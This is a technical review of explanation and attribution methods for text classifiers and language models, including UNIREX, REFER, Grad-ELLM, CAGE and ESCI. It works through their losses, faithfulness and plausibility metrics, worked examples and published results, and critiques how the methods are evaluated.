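L2E (Learning to Explain), which Situ and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a model to predict the scores that an attribution algorithm, such as integrated gradients, has given to many texts. The model is fast because it needs only one pass per text, but it still learns to reproduce the algorithm's output.

Saliency guided training (SGT), which Ismail and colleagues proposed in the same year, keeps the formula and trains the task model to suit it. During training, the attribution algorithm picks the highest-scoring words, and an extra loss penalises the task model if its output for those words alone differs from its output for the full text.

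In Chan and colleagues' tests on SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, SGT improved sufficiency from 0.258 to 0.113 (lower is better) compared with ordinary integrated gradients. Accuracy was 94.4 per cent, against 93.8 for the ordinary model. The highlights agreed with people's about as well as the ordinary model's did, with an AUPRC of 0.514 against 0.499. Adding a loss based on human highlights didn't improve agreement, with an AUPRC of 0.504.

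### The joint loss

UNIREX trains the task model and the extractor together. Both are BERT-type networks. Most of each network is a text encoder, which computes a vector for every token, and a small output head turns these vectors into the task model's prediction or the extractor's scores. (In the 2016 pipeline, "encoder" meant the predictor.) In one version, the two models have separate encoders, which gives the extractor more capacity to learn what people would highlight. In the other, they share an encoder, so the extractor works from the same vectors as the task model.

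Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_task + α_c × L_comp + α_s × L_suff + α_p × L_plaus

L_task is the usual classification loss. The next two correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and r is the highlight, they are

L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE(x without r)) + m_c

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(r alone) − CE(x)) + m_s

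The margins m_c and m_s stop the losses from falling below zero. Without a margin, training could keep lowering L_comp forever by making the model more and more wrong about texts with the highlight removed.

In the invented film review, the probability of "positive" is 0.95. If m_c is 1, removing "superb" and "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.50, so L_comp is 0.05 − 0.69 + 1 = 0.36. Removing only "superb" lowers it to 0.93, which gives a loss of 0.98. The loss for the two-word highlight would reach zero if removing both words lowered the probability to 0.35.

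Chan and colleagues compute these losses with the correct label instead of the predicted label used in the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics, because the predicted label keeps changing during training. They average each loss over several highlight lengths.

L_plaus is a binary classification loss applied to each token. It penalises the extractor for giving low scores to tokens that people marked and high scores to tokens that they didn't.

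### Which parts each loss can train

Selecting the top k per cent of tokens is a discrete step, so gradients can't pass through it. The faithfulness losses can therefore change how the task model responds to a highlight, but they can't directly train the extractor to choose a better one.

| Part | Losses that train it |
|---|---|
| Task model's encoder, if separate | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
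| Extractor's encoder, if separate | Plausibility |
| Shared encoder | All four |
| Task model's output head | Task, comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
| Extractor's output head | Plausibility |

With separate encoders, the extractor learns only from human highlights. It estimates which words people would mark, without access to the task model's prediction. The faithfulness losses then train the task model to depend on those words, so any gain in faithfulness comes from changing the task model.

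This can be useful to someone building a new classifier, who may want it to rely on words people consider relevant. It doesn't help someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use, because UNIREX would change that classifier. If they used the separate extractor with the unchanged classifier, the highlights would show only what people would probably mark.

With a shared encoder, the faithfulness losses also influence the extractor indirectly, by changing the vectors it uses to compute scores. Chan and colleagues say this approximates training the whole system end to end. UNIREX can also use integrated gradients as the extractor and train only the task model, much as SGT does but with both faithfulness losses.

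The learned extractors need human highlights, which are expensive, but they can work with very few. Chan and colleagues fill half of each training batch with annotated examples, repeating them as needed. With highlights for only 0.5 per cent of the SST training sentences, or about 35, the AUPRC was still around 0.75. A learned extractor also takes only about a ninth as long as integrated gradients with three steps.

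### Results on five datasets

The main experiment compared the methods on five English datasets, with BigBird-Base used for every model and results averaged over three training runs. The table shows task performance in per cent, measured as accuracy for SST and CoS-E and as macro F1 for the others. A2R is the pipeline that adds a second predictor during training to avoid getting stuck on poor highlights.

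| Method | SST | Movies | CoS-E | MultiRC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 93.8 | 95.3 | 63.6 | 69.8 | 90.8 |
| SGT | 94.4 | 96.3 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 90.2 |
| FRESH | 78.8 | 94.0 | 24.8 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| A2R | 79.4 | 79.8 | 21.8 | 36.4 | 52.7 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders | 93.8 | 94.3 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 90.5 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 93.7 | 94.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 90.6 |

The shared-encoder version of UNIREX never scores more than 1.5 points below the ordinary classifier that integrated gradients is used to explain. FRESH loses 15 points on SST and 39 on CoS-E, where guessing among the five answers would score 20 per cent.

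The learned extractors also agree much better with human highlights. On SST, the shared-encoder version has an AUPRC of 0.826, compared with 0.499 for integrated gradients. On Movies, the figures are 0.917 and 0.089.

The best evidence that fixed formulas limit plausibility comes from a version of UNIREX with integrated gradients as its extractor. Chan and colleagues trained its task model with all four losses, including the one for human highlights, but the extractor's AUPRC on SST was only 0.476. When they replaced the fixed sum that turns each token's gradients into a score with a small trained network, the AUPRC rose to 0.548.

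The results for faithfulness are less favourable to UNIREX. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) followed by sufficiency (lower is better).

| Method | SST | Movies | CoS-E | MultiRC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.142 / 0.256 | 0.184 / 0.107 | 0.331 / 0.352 | 0.222 / 0.120 | 0.313 / 0.380 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 / 0.258 | 0.134 / 0.219 | 0.216 / 0.378 | 0.162 / 0.222 | 0.308 / 0.414 |
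| SGT | 0.147 / 0.113 | 0.124 / 0.071 | 0.197 / 0.324 | 0.214 / 0.033 | 0.288 / 0.361 |
| FRESH | 0.219 / 0 | 0.234 / 0 | 0.037 / 0 | 0.176 / 0 | 0.120 / 0 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders | 0.319 / 0.167 | 0.283 / 0.216 | 0.293 / 0.321 | 0.135 / 0.165 | 0.335 / 0.346 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.302 / 0.113 | 0.313 / 0.213 | 0.390 / 0.424 | 0.198 / 0.171 | 0.353 / 0.356 |

FRESH always has a sufficiency of zero because its predictor receives only the highlight, so removing the rest of the text doesn't change the output.

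SST and e-SNLI are the only datasets where both learned versions of UNIREX beat the plain gradient of an ordinary classifier on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On MultiRC, the plain gradient beats both versions on both measures. On Movies, both versions have higher comprehensiveness than the plain gradient, but their sufficiency is about twice as bad.

On MultiRC, UNIREX can score much better on faithfulness if it uses integrated gradients as the extractor and trains the task model only for accuracy and faithfulness. This version has a comprehensiveness of 0.505 and a sufficiency of −0.071, but an AUPRC of 0.188, compared with 0.717 for the shared-encoder version. On this dataset, users of UNIREX still have to choose between highlights that score well on faithfulness and highlights that resemble the ones people choose.

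### How the normalised score works

The headline result is that the best version of UNIREX beats the strongest baseline by an average of 32.9 per cent. This is a relative gain in an index that Chan and colleagues call Normalized Relative Gain (NRG). For each measure, the index places a method between the worst and best results in the comparison:

normalised score = (result − worst) / (best − worst)

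The faithfulness score averages the normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the plausibility score averages the normalised AUPRC and token F1. Task performance has a single measure. The composite is the average of the three scores.

On SST, comprehensiveness ranged from 0.012 to 0.319 across the methods. FRESH had 0.219, so its normalised score is 0.207 / 0.307 = 0.674. Its sufficiency of 0 was the best, which gives a score of 1. The two scores average 0.837, higher than the 0.807 for shared-encoder UNIREX. But FRESH's accuracy of 78.8 per cent was the lowest in the comparison, so its task score is 0. With a plausibility score of 0.152, its composite score is only 0.330.

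The strongest baseline overall was a version of A2R that also learns from human highlights. The table shows averages over the five datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Task performance | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2R with human highlights | 0.678 | 0.978 | 0.194 | 0.617 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.529 | 0.976 | 0.956 | 0.820 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders, no faithfulness losses | 0.256 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.748 |

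The 32.9 per cent gain is a rise from 0.617 to 0.820 on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes entirely from task performance. Plausibility is almost the same for both methods, and UNIREX has the lower faithfulness score. Even without the faithfulness losses, UNIREX scores 21 per cent above A2R, because an ordinary classifier paired with a good imitation of human highlights does very well on two of the three requirements.

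The index can also make poor highlights look faithful. L2E has the lowest comprehensiveness on SST, 0.012, so removing its highlights hardly affects the prediction. But its faithfulness score is 0.487, above the 0.297 for integrated gradients, the method it imitates, because its sufficiency is close to zero.

A method's composite score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. On CoS-E, integrated gradients scores 0.578 in Chan and colleagues' table. The later paper *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) reuses the same raw results and reports 0.534, but it leaves out L2E and the plain gradient, which had set the bottom of the plausibility scale.

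### How strong the rival methods were

The main comparison used a weak, three-step version of integrated gradients. With 50 steps, integrated gradients has a comprehensiveness of 0.265 on SST, close to the 0.302 of shared-encoder UNIREX, which varied by 0.039 between runs. Its sufficiency is still much worse than UNIREX's, at 0.199 compared with 0.113 (lower is better).

Under the same index, integrated gradients with 50 steps would have a composite score of about 0.67 on SST. That is higher than the score of any method in the main comparison that doesn't use human highlights, including the version of UNIREX built on integrated gradients (0.639). That version also used only three steps, so it might improve with more steps too.

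FRESH was at a disadvantage because it chose its snippets with the same three-step scores. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests on SST, FRESH scored about 11 points lower with integrated gradients than with scaled attention. Most of the 15 points that FRESH loses in the UNIREX comparison may therefore come from a poor choice of scores.

Highlight length may be another reason. Chan and colleagues say they average all their results over highlights of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens. In a 17-token SST sentence, the two shortest highlights are each less than one token. If the average includes the accuracy of the pipelines, some of the pipelines' predictors received almost no text.

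Short highlights are especially harmful on CoS-E, where the model scores each possible answer using the question and that answer as input. If the highlight leaves out the answer, the predictor can't distinguish between the five options. This could explain why FRESH did little better than guessing.

A2R seems to have failed to train on MultiRC. Its macro F1 was 36.4 in all three runs, the score a classifier gets by always choosing the more common answer. Results like this show that pipelines are hard to train, but not that hiding text makes good accuracy impossible. On Movies, for example, FRESH came within 1.3 points of the full-text model.

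### Training on the measures used for evaluation

UNIREX trains its task model on losses based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and Chan and colleagues then judge its faithfulness by the same two measures. They also chose the loss weights using the composite score on validation data. Good results therefore show that the training worked, but they are weaker evidence that the highlights explain the model.

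One experiment in UNIREX illustrates the problem. UNIREX trained SST task models with the faithfulness losses but took the highlights from different sources, including random scores and the words that human annotators had left unmarked.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, no faithfulness training | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.81 |
| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.05 |
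| Words people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.81 |
| Words people left unmarked | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 92.97 |

After this training, random highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness than integrated gradients did on an ordinary classifier. Random words can't reveal what a model relies on, so the model had probably learned to become less confident whenever words were missing. Highlighting the words that people considered irrelevant doubled comprehensiveness. But sufficiency got worse in both cases, so using both measures gives some protection against misleading scores.

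Each loss mainly improves its own measure. When Chan and colleagues trained the shared-encoder version without the sufficiency loss, its comprehensiveness rose from 0.302 to 0.350, but its sufficiency worsened from 0.113 to 0.310. Without the comprehensiveness loss, comprehensiveness fell to 0.166.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how much someone could improve the scores without changing any highlight. The method adds a detector, a second BERT model trained to classify an input as a complete text, a highlight alone or a text with its highlight removed. The system then returns the original classifier's output for a complete text, full confidence in the label for a highlight alone, and zero confidence in it for a text with the highlight removed.

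The table shows results on Movies, where each highlight contains the top 10 per cent of tokens. Lower sufficiency is better, as elsewhere in this comparison, although the original paper reverses the sign.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | With detector | Sufficiency, original | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
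| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 throughout. With the detector, random highlights scored better on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it. Sufficiency changed less because the original classifier was already confident when given only the highlight.

UNIREX's comprehensiveness loss rewards similar behaviour, although UNIREX contains no such detector. The detector classified the type of input correctly at least 85 per cent of the time on Movies, so a BERT-type model can learn to detect missing words. Chan and colleagues did not test whether their task models do this.

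In a transfer experiment, Chan and colleagues applied models trained on SST to hate speech detection without further training. The version with separate encoders had an F1 score of only 10.4 per cent, but its comprehensiveness (0.167) and sufficiency (0.115) were both better than those of integrated gradients (0.135 and 0.245). Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness can carry over to tasks the model performs badly. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the model may also have carried over a general reaction to incomplete text.

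A separately trained judge such as EVAL-X can also be misled. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* builds highlights using only the classifier's predicted label and the words most typical of that label in the training data. With 100 words per highlight, EVAL-X predicted the correct label 92.4 per cent of the time, almost as often as the classifier itself (92.5 per cent). These words are evidence for the label, but they don't show how the classifier reached its prediction.

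### What people made of the highlights

Chan and colleagues also ran a user study, which avoids scoring a method on its own training objective. Five annotators read 50 SST sentences with highlights from different methods, guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative", and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a second task, they saw the prediction and rated how well the highlight fitted it, from 1 to 5. All the highlights for a sentence had the same number of words as the human highlight.

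| Highlights | Correct guesses (%) | Confidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 3.02 | not rated |
| Human | 81.2 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| SGT with human highlights | 80.8 | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| A2R with human highlights | 41.2 | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients | 72.0 | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders | 83.6 | 2.77 | 3.96 |

In the first two rows, a guess counts as correct if it matches the true label, because there is no model prediction to guess.

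A2R's highlights agree with human ones almost as well as those of UNIREX with separate encoders (an AUPRC of 0.856 against 0.858 on SST). Yet people guessed A2R's predictions correctly only 41.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R's highlight resembled the human one, but A2R predicted "positive". The annotators gave this highlight the lowest possible rating for fit, while UNIREX, which predicted "negative", received 4.8.

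This is the clearest example of the problem with measuring plausibility by gold rationales, which justify only the correct label. Chan and colleagues attribute the low figure to A2R's frequent errors. That is hard to reconcile with its 81 per cent accuracy on the SST test set, because people who guessed the true label should have matched most of its predictions. Either the model did unusually badly on these 50 sentences, or the study used a worse training run.

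UNIREX had the best results of the automatic methods, but its lead over SGT in correct guesses was only 2.8 points, well within the variation between annotators. Agreement between annotators was also low. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.25 for the guesses and 0.16 for the ratings of fit.

People guessed the true label most often when they saw no highlights. UNIREX's predictions are right about 94 per cent of the time, so someone who reads the sentence without highlights would probably predict them about as well as someone who sees the highlights. The study therefore supports the claim that UNIREX's highlights look reasonable, but not that they help people anticipate its predictions.

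### REFER: letting the faithfulness losses reach the extractor

REFER removes the main obstacle in UNIREX's training by letting the faithfulness losses train the extractor directly. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini do this with AIMLE, which estimates gradients through discrete choices. Roughly, AIMLE selects the top k per cent of words using the current scores, then selects again after shifting each score in the direction that should lower the loss. Training raises the scores of words selected only the second time and lowers those of words selected only the first time. AIMLE adjusts the size of the shift automatically.

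This greatly improved sufficiency on e-SNLI, where REFER scored 0.059 compared with 0.356 for shared-encoder UNIREX. Comprehensiveness was slightly lower (0.329 against 0.353), and accuracy and agreement with human highlights were about the same. The abstract reports an 11 per cent gain in the composite score on this dataset.

REFER's abstract also claims a 3 per cent gain on CoS-E, but in the detailed results UNIREX with separate encoders has a composite score of 0.813, slightly above REFER's best of 0.808. When Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the loss weights on CoS-E, plausibility tended to fall slightly as faithfulness rose, so training the extractor directly did not remove the trade-off between them.

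Training on highlights also didn't make the model better at unfamiliar texts. Models trained on e-SNLI with the highlight losses had an accuracy of 74.1 per cent on MNLI, which covers a wider range of writing, and 66.1 per cent on HANS, which contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Without those losses, accuracy was 74.7 and 67.1 per cent. Faithfulness scores improved on both datasets, but REFER had trained on the same measures, so this improvement has the same weakness as the UNIREX results.

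Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also compared REFER's highlights for correct and wrong predictions on e-SNLI.

| Measure | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.331 | 0.306 |
| Sufficiency | 0.049 | 0.157 |
| Token F1 | 0.802 | 0.701 |
| AUPRC | 0.883 | 0.735 |

Even when the model was wrong, its highlights agreed fairly well with the words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini conclude that the model doesn't rely strongly on these words when it makes a mistake. But comprehensiveness fell only slightly, meaning that removing the highlighted words affected wrong predictions almost as much as correct ones, which suggests that the model does rely on them. The same words may be relevant to more than one label. If one sentence says that a man is pushing a cart and the other that a woman is smoking, "man" and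 "woman" matter whether the model answers "contradiction" or "neutral". So a highlight can match the human one perfectly without showing why the model chose the wrong label.

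## Attribution for models that generate text

A model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token, whereas a classifier makes one prediction per text. Attribution algorithms can explain each token's prediction separately. Explaining a sentence or a whole answer also requires deciding which part of the output to explain, how to combine scores from many steps, and how to treat influence that passes through text the model wrote earlier. These decisions add heuristics to those that attribution already relies on. Training a model with attribution in mind removes some heuristics, but so far it has helped less with highlighting the input than with explaining outputs in terms of concepts.

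### From one prediction to many

Most language models generate one token at a time and add each new token to the input for the next step. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, so a method such as integrated gradients can score each earlier token for its influence on the prediction.

Suppose a user asks, "Ann buys 3 red apples and 4 green ones at £2 each and pays with £20. How much change does she get?" The model writes, "7 apples cost £14, so she gets £6." This example and its scores below are invented. The user might want an explanation of the "6" or of the whole sentence. A highlight for the "6" might contain only numbers, while a highlight for the whole sentence might also contain "apples", which the model repeated from the question.

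To explain several tokens at once, most methods add up or average the scores for each of them. Adding has a clear meaning when a method removes words and records log-probabilities, because the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If removing a phrase from the prompt lowers the log-probabilities of three tokens by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, it lowers the log-probability of all three together by 1.8. But this sum weights every token equally, so a drop for the word "so" counts as much as an equal drop for the "6".

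This calculation also keeps the original answer fixed while the prompt changes. Removing "3 red apples" may then barely affect the probability of "6", because the model's own text still contains "£14". The phrase looks unimportant even though the model's arithmetic started from it. Letting the model write a new answer to the shortened prompt would show the full effect, but it requires choosing a way to measure how similar two texts are.

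### Grad-ELLM: gradients and attention at each step

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, an attribution algorithm designed for generation. Grad-ELLM scores the earlier tokens by combining attention with the gradient of the next token's logit.

In each layer, attention computes a vector o for the current position. It is a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each earlier token: o = Σ λᵢvᵢ, where λᵢ is the attention weight of token i. Let w be the gradient of the logit with respect to o. The score of token i in that layer is

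Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c)

where c runs over the entries of the vectors. Suppose w = (2, −1). A token with the value vector (1, 0.5) and a weight of 0.6 scores 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.9. A token with the vector (0.5, 2) and a weight of 0.4 would score 0.4 × (1 − 2) = −0.4, which becomes 0. Grad-ELLM therefore can't show that a word counted against the output. It adds up the scores over several layers and then combines them over generation steps, though Huang and Chan give no formula for the second part.

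The choice of weight λᵢ also affects the result. A model normally computes its attention weights with softmax, which exaggerates differences. Three tokens with similarities of 5, 3 and 0 to the current position would get weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Grad-ELLM instead rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1, which gives 1, 0.6 and 0. This spreads the scores over more tokens but isn't always better. When Huang and Chan removed tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's input in order of their scores, softmax weights identified the influential tokens slightly better (0.284 against 0.269, where higher is better). With Mistral-7B, the two versions were about equal.

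The second is the number of layers. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and kept the best setting for each dataset and model. They judged the settings by the same measures they then used to compare Grad-ELLM with other methods, most of which ran with default settings.

Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per text on film reviews with the Llama model. Integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds, and value zeroing, which blanks out tokens one at a time inside the model, took 45.2 seconds.

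### Comparing methods that keep different amounts of text

Huang and Chan's larger contribution, from January 2026, concerns how researchers compare such methods. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras had introduced "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness to avoid deleting words outright according to a fixed cut-off, and Zhao and Shan adapted them to models that generate text in 2024. A token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the probability of keeping it. A program draws random versions of the input accordingly, sets the embeddings of dropped tokens to zero, and measures how far the model's output probabilities move. If D is this distance and "blank" is an input with every embedding set to zero, then

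soft sufficiency = max(0, D(blank) − D(kept)) / D(blank)

soft comprehensiveness = D(removed) / D(blank)

For "removed", the program keeps each token with a probability of one minus its score. Higher is better for both measures, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

The flaw is that a method's average score determines how much text is kept. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Both rank the same token highest, but the first keeps 1.2 tokens on average and the second keeps 3. The second will therefore usually preserve the output better, regardless of how good its scores are.

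Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. With π = 0.5, α is about 0.46 for the first method and 2.5 for the second. The first method's scores become 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35, and the second's become 0.77, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41. Both methods then keep two tokens on average, but the first keeps the top token more often and the others less often. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

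The table shows soft sufficiency for Llama on IMDb film reviews before and after the correction.

| Method | Words kept on average, uncorrected | Soft sufficiency, uncorrected | Soft sufficiency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
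| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

After the correction, random scores drop from second place to last, and attention and value zeroing move from the bottom two places to the top two. The uncorrected ranking had largely reflected how many words each method kept.

The corrected measures don't produce a clear winner. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remains. Grad-ELLM has the best average corrected comprehensiveness over five datasets, with 0.919 on Llama against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, but this lead comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. Values above 1 occur when removing the highlighted tokens changes the output more than blanking everything does. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly below value zeroing and attention at 0.57. On Mistral,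 its lead over DeepLIFT is 0.003, and on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, its lead over attention is 0.004.

The ranking also depends on whether the attention weights can change after tokens are removed. When Huang and Chan held the weights at their original values, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine methods for comprehensiveness on Llama. This correction makes the comparison fairer, but zeroed embeddings are still unlike anything in ordinary text, so the objection about out-of-distribution inputs also applies.

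### CAGE: following influence through the model's own text

Grad-ELLM scores each step separately. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses influence that passes through earlier output. Its method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), can use any attribution algorithm for the individual steps.

CAGE first scores how strongly each generated token depends on every earlier token, including those the model wrote itself. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the weights for each generated token add up to 1. In the apple example, the weights for the three numbers in the answer might be as follows.

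| Generated number | "3" | "4" | "£2" | "£20" | "7" | "14" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Direct attribution for "6" uses only the prompt columns of the last row, so "£20" is the only number in the question with a score. CAGE passes the remaining 0.5 back through "14". The influences on "14" are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "3", the same for "4", and 0.4 for "£2". Half of each counts towards "6", so the final scores are 0.15 for "3", 0.15 for "4", 0.20 for "£2" and 0.50 for "£20", which again add up to 1.

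Each score is a sum over paths, and the weight of a path is the product of its steps. For "3", the only path runs through "7" and "14", with a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the matrix A holds all the direct weights, the total influences are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths with one intermediate token, and A³ covers paths with two. The series ends because tokens can only influence later ones. To explain several tokens, CAGE adds up their rows, so the equal weighting of output tokens remains.

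### What chaining gains

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of 4 and 8 billion. They scored whole sentences to reduce computation. One dataset contained arithmetic problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences, another contained long questions that need several steps of reasoning, and a third asked the model to list three of nine given facts.

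On the arithmetic problems, every original sentence counts as necessary. Coverage is the fraction of these sentences whose attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total. If the four numbers in the apple question were four sentences, an equal share would be 0.25 and the accepted range would be 0.125 to 0.375. CAGE's scores would give a coverage of 0.75, because only "£20" falls outside the range. Direct attribution would give a coverage of 0, because "£20" has all the attribution.

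They also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The table shows the results of both tests for the arithmetic problems. In each cell, the first number is for direct attribution and the second is for CAGE. Higher coverage and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method for single steps | Llama 3 8B: coverage | Llama 3 8B: deletion | Qwen 3 8B: coverage | Qwen 3 8B: deletion |
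|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.429 → 0.412 | 0.582 → 0.580 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.429 → 0.409 | 0.406 → 0.399 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
| Removal, change in all output probabilities | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.238 → 0.222 | 0.423 → 0.446 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| Replacement by likely text (ReAGent) | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.277 → 0.218 | 0.250 → 0.436 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
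| Removal, change in log-probability | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.285 → 0.221 | 0.230 → 0.425 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

Across all four models, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40 per cent. It did better in all 120 deletion comparisons, with average gains of 16 per cent on the arithmetic problems and 11 per cent on the other two datasets.

The consistency is convincing evidence that direct attribution misses something. The coverage gains are harder to interpret, because the measure gives higher scores to evenly spread attribution and chaining tends to spread it. The choice of single-step method also matters a great deal. On Qwen 3 8B, direct integrated gradients covers more of the necessary sentences than CAGE does with any of the removal methods.

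### What chaining assumes

CAGE assumes that influence flows through sentences in fixed proportions. Suppose a model writes, "The hotel is in Paris and costs £90", using one prompt sentence for the city and another for the price. If its next sentence uses only the price, CAGE still passes some of the influence back to the prompt sentence about the city, because a single weight for the hotel sentence doesn't separate the city from the price.

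The same difficulty affects one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, in which a model listed three facts and they used CAGE to explain the last two. CAGE also gave a score to the prompt sentence that the first fact came from, which they take as a sign that the model was keeping track of facts it had already used. That is plausible, but any influence of the first listed fact on the later ones, even on their style or format, would produce this score.

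Normalising the weights hides how strongly a sentence depends on the earlier text overall, and setting negative scores to zero removes inhibiting influences. Walker and Ewetz defend both choices with a test on 100 of the multi-step questions. With sentence removal on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 for the full method, 0.212 without normalisation and 0.214 when they also allowed negative scores. Direct attribution scored 0.241. But with attention times integrated gradients, omitting normalisation gave a slightly better score than the full method (0.346 against 0.351), so the best rule may depend on the scores it is applied to.

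### Removing sentences and fitting a surrogate

Another approach treats the whole answer, or a selected part of it, as a single output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024, which applies LIME to a model's context. It removes whole sentences, records how probable the original answer remains, and fits a linear model to the results. A penalty pushes most of the coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones show which sentences supported the answer. This avoids adding up scores from separate steps, but because the answer stays fixed, explaining only its last sentence still has the problem with intermediate text described earlier.

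ContextCite requires the probability of a given answer, which many commercial services don't provide. LIME can work without it by generating a new answer to each shortened prompt and comparing the texts, but this takes many queries. In an August 2026 comparison, this version of LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, and the prompts averaged about 15 sentences.

The comparison comes from Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. Their own method, ESCI, fits one surrogate for all prompts instead of a new one each time. It has two stages:

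1. Collect prompts and the target model's responses, and train a surrogate to give each pair an energy, a number that is low when the two fit together. The surrogate learns to distinguish real pairs from responses by people or other models, and from pairs that combine parts of different prompts and responses.
2. Train a second network, the interpreter, to select prompt sentences for a chosen output sentence. Its loss is the energy of the selected sentences with the output sentence, minus the energy of the unselected ones with it, plus a penalty for selecting more.

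The interpreter's loss resembles the faithfulness losses in UNIREX in that it favors selections where the selected text fits the output and the rest does not. However, it measures fit with the surrogate instead of the model being explained. After training, the interpreter needs one pass through a small network and no further queries. Training took about 20,000 queries, as many as LIME needs for 20 prompts.

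Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections by asking the target model to write new biographies from lists of facts, once with only the selected facts and once without them. A separate model judged how well each new text supported the original output sentence. The table gives the difference between the two results, so higher is better. The last column uses the probability of the original sentence instead of the judge's rating.

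| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, judged | Gemma 2 9B, judged | Llama 3.1 8B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 |
| LIME without probabilities | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in facts and output | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 |

ESCI scores close to LIME on the judged test and uses much less compute per prompt. A version of LIME that uses the model's probabilities, which makes it more like ContextCite, scored 0.149 on Llama. Simple word matching beats every other method on the probability test. Word matching may suit this task better than open-ended answers, because most sentences here restate a fact from the list.

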